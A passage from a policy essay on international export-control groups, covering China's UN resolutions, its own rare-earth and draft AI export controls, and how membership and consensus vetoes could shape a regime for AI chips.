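China argues the opposite about the wider system. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), noted "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. It also said that control arrangements should be "transparent and open to participation by all States", and open participation is a much bigger demand than transparency.

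In a 2022 submission to the United Nations, China wrote that the existing export-control groups played important roles and that it drew on their lists. But it called the groups insufficiently inclusive and transparent, and accused certain states of trying to turn them into a new CoCom. It wanted exporters, importers and users to negotiate the lists jointly, instead of leaving them to the groups' members.

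Canada replied in the same UN report that the groups publish their lists, explain changes to outsiders and admit states on objective criteria. It called the charge of undue restrictions "simply untrue", since the guidelines rest on consensus. Belgium added that export controls had a minimal effect on trade. Canada was right about the openness, but the consensus is only among members, so importers outside the groups have no vote on what goes into the lists.

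Support for the resolution grew to 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in 2024. SIPRI (2024) attributes this partly to Chinese lobbying and partly to developing countries' own grievances, which concern Western sanctions and national controls perhaps more than the groups. The 2024 text also softened the demand on membership, calling for groups that were "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" instead of open to everyone. The Assembly adopted the resolution for a fourth time in December 2026. In Xinhua's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the vote and condemned the abuse of export controls to build a "technology iron curtain".

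### China's own controls

China's 2022 submission defended each state's sovereign right to control exports but condemned "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of one country's law to control conduct in others. Three years later China adopted the practice itself, claiming for the first time to control certain foreign-made goods because they contained Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics (Jones Day, *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, 2025). The method resembles the American rules that had cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories. According to Chambers (2026), China announced the measures in October 2025, partly in response to new American controls, and a month later, after trade talks with Washington, suspended them for a year.

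On 16 October 2026, China proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, along with AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that technology already published as open source would be exempt. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November.

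China's commerce ministry presented the draft as routine and, in the words of Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), "not directed at any specific country". Wassenaar's founders had made almost the same promise. It reassured few people in Beijing when Western governments made it, and there is little reason to expect it to reassure more people in Washington.

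These controls narrow China's standing objection, because a government that restricts its own AI exports can hardly deny that other states have the right to do so. China can still object that the United States uses that right to hold back a rival, or decides alone who deserves the technology. This narrower objection leaves more room for a bargain, because both governments now have technology they want to protect. If China restricts the deployment of its largest models abroad, it may eventually want a way to check where they are running.

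### Published rules, membership and politics

India had been able to read the NSG's guidelines for thirty years before it accepted the group in 2008, so publication alone was not enough. All four groups publish their lists, but in its 2022 submission China promised to support the development of the NSG, to which it belongs, and offered the other three only dialogue.

Membership is only part of the explanation. The NSG's rules also favour China, because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state and the suppliers do not require it to open all its facilities. The groups also choose applicants that already behave much like members. The Australia Group, for example, expects candidates to have working export controls before they join. So some of the apparent effect of admission must predate it.

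The order of events helps separate the causes. For both Russia and India, political relations changed first, then the denial ended or eased, and membership came last. Russia's relations with the West improved before CoCom closed in 1994, and Russia joined the talks on its successor almost 18 months later. India reached a nuclear agreement with the United States in 2005, received its waiver in 2008 and entered its first group in 2016. Neither state had to join a group that was still treating it as the main target.

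Lipson put more weight on shared norms. He argued that Russia had cooperated partly because its leaders in the early 1990s wanted to belong to the Western community of states, and he hoped that officials would gradually learn the habits of export control through membership. He therefore favoured admitting some countries with imperfect records. Russia's later conduct counts against that hope. Russia remained a member after invading Ukraine in 2022, but membership did not preserve the cooperation that better relations had made possible.

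Membership also does not guarantee political support. SIPRI found that Russia, Kazakhstan and South Africa, each a member of at least one group, had voted for all three of China's resolutions by 2024. Brazil switched from abstaining to voting in favour that year, when it was the outgoing chair of two groups. India, once among the fiercest critics, abstained. SIPRI saw few signs that the votes had harmed the groups' practical work, in which China continued to take part. Membership seems to secure participation, which would be enough for a verification system.

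The sequence is discouraging for AI chips because the United States would be asking China to accept location checks while still using them to deny it chips. Following Wassenaar more closely would mean ending or greatly loosening the denial, founding a new body that includes China, and letting that body take over any technical methods worth keeping. Much of the engineering could survive such a change, as CoCom's lists did, but the export controls that motivated it might not.

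### The price of admission

Admitting a former target also lets it obstruct the group's decisions. Russia has reportedly vetoed recent additions to Wassenaar's control lists, and SIPRI reports that consensus has often been very hard to reach since 2022 in all three groups Russia belongs to. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inclusion had already given Russia more access to Western technology, which benefited its military. The Center suggests reviving parts of CoCom to keep technology from Russia and China.

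Western governments have partly worked around the problem. Wolf and Weinstein describe American allies changing their own laws to pursue aims beyond those of the four groups. Wassenaar's rules permit this because each government makes its own export decisions, so Russia can't block a national list the way it can block the common one. As a result, a smaller circle of allies coordinates controls against Russia and China, which looks much like the new CoCom that China had complained about.

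A group that governed AI chips by consensus would be more vulnerable to such a veto. Designers bring out new chips almost every year, so if one state refused to update the control list, the list would soon cover only old hardware. Members could limit the damage by agreeing at the start on a formula, such as a computing-performance threshold, that would cover new chips without another vote. They would still need everyone's consent to change the formula when chip designers found a way around it.
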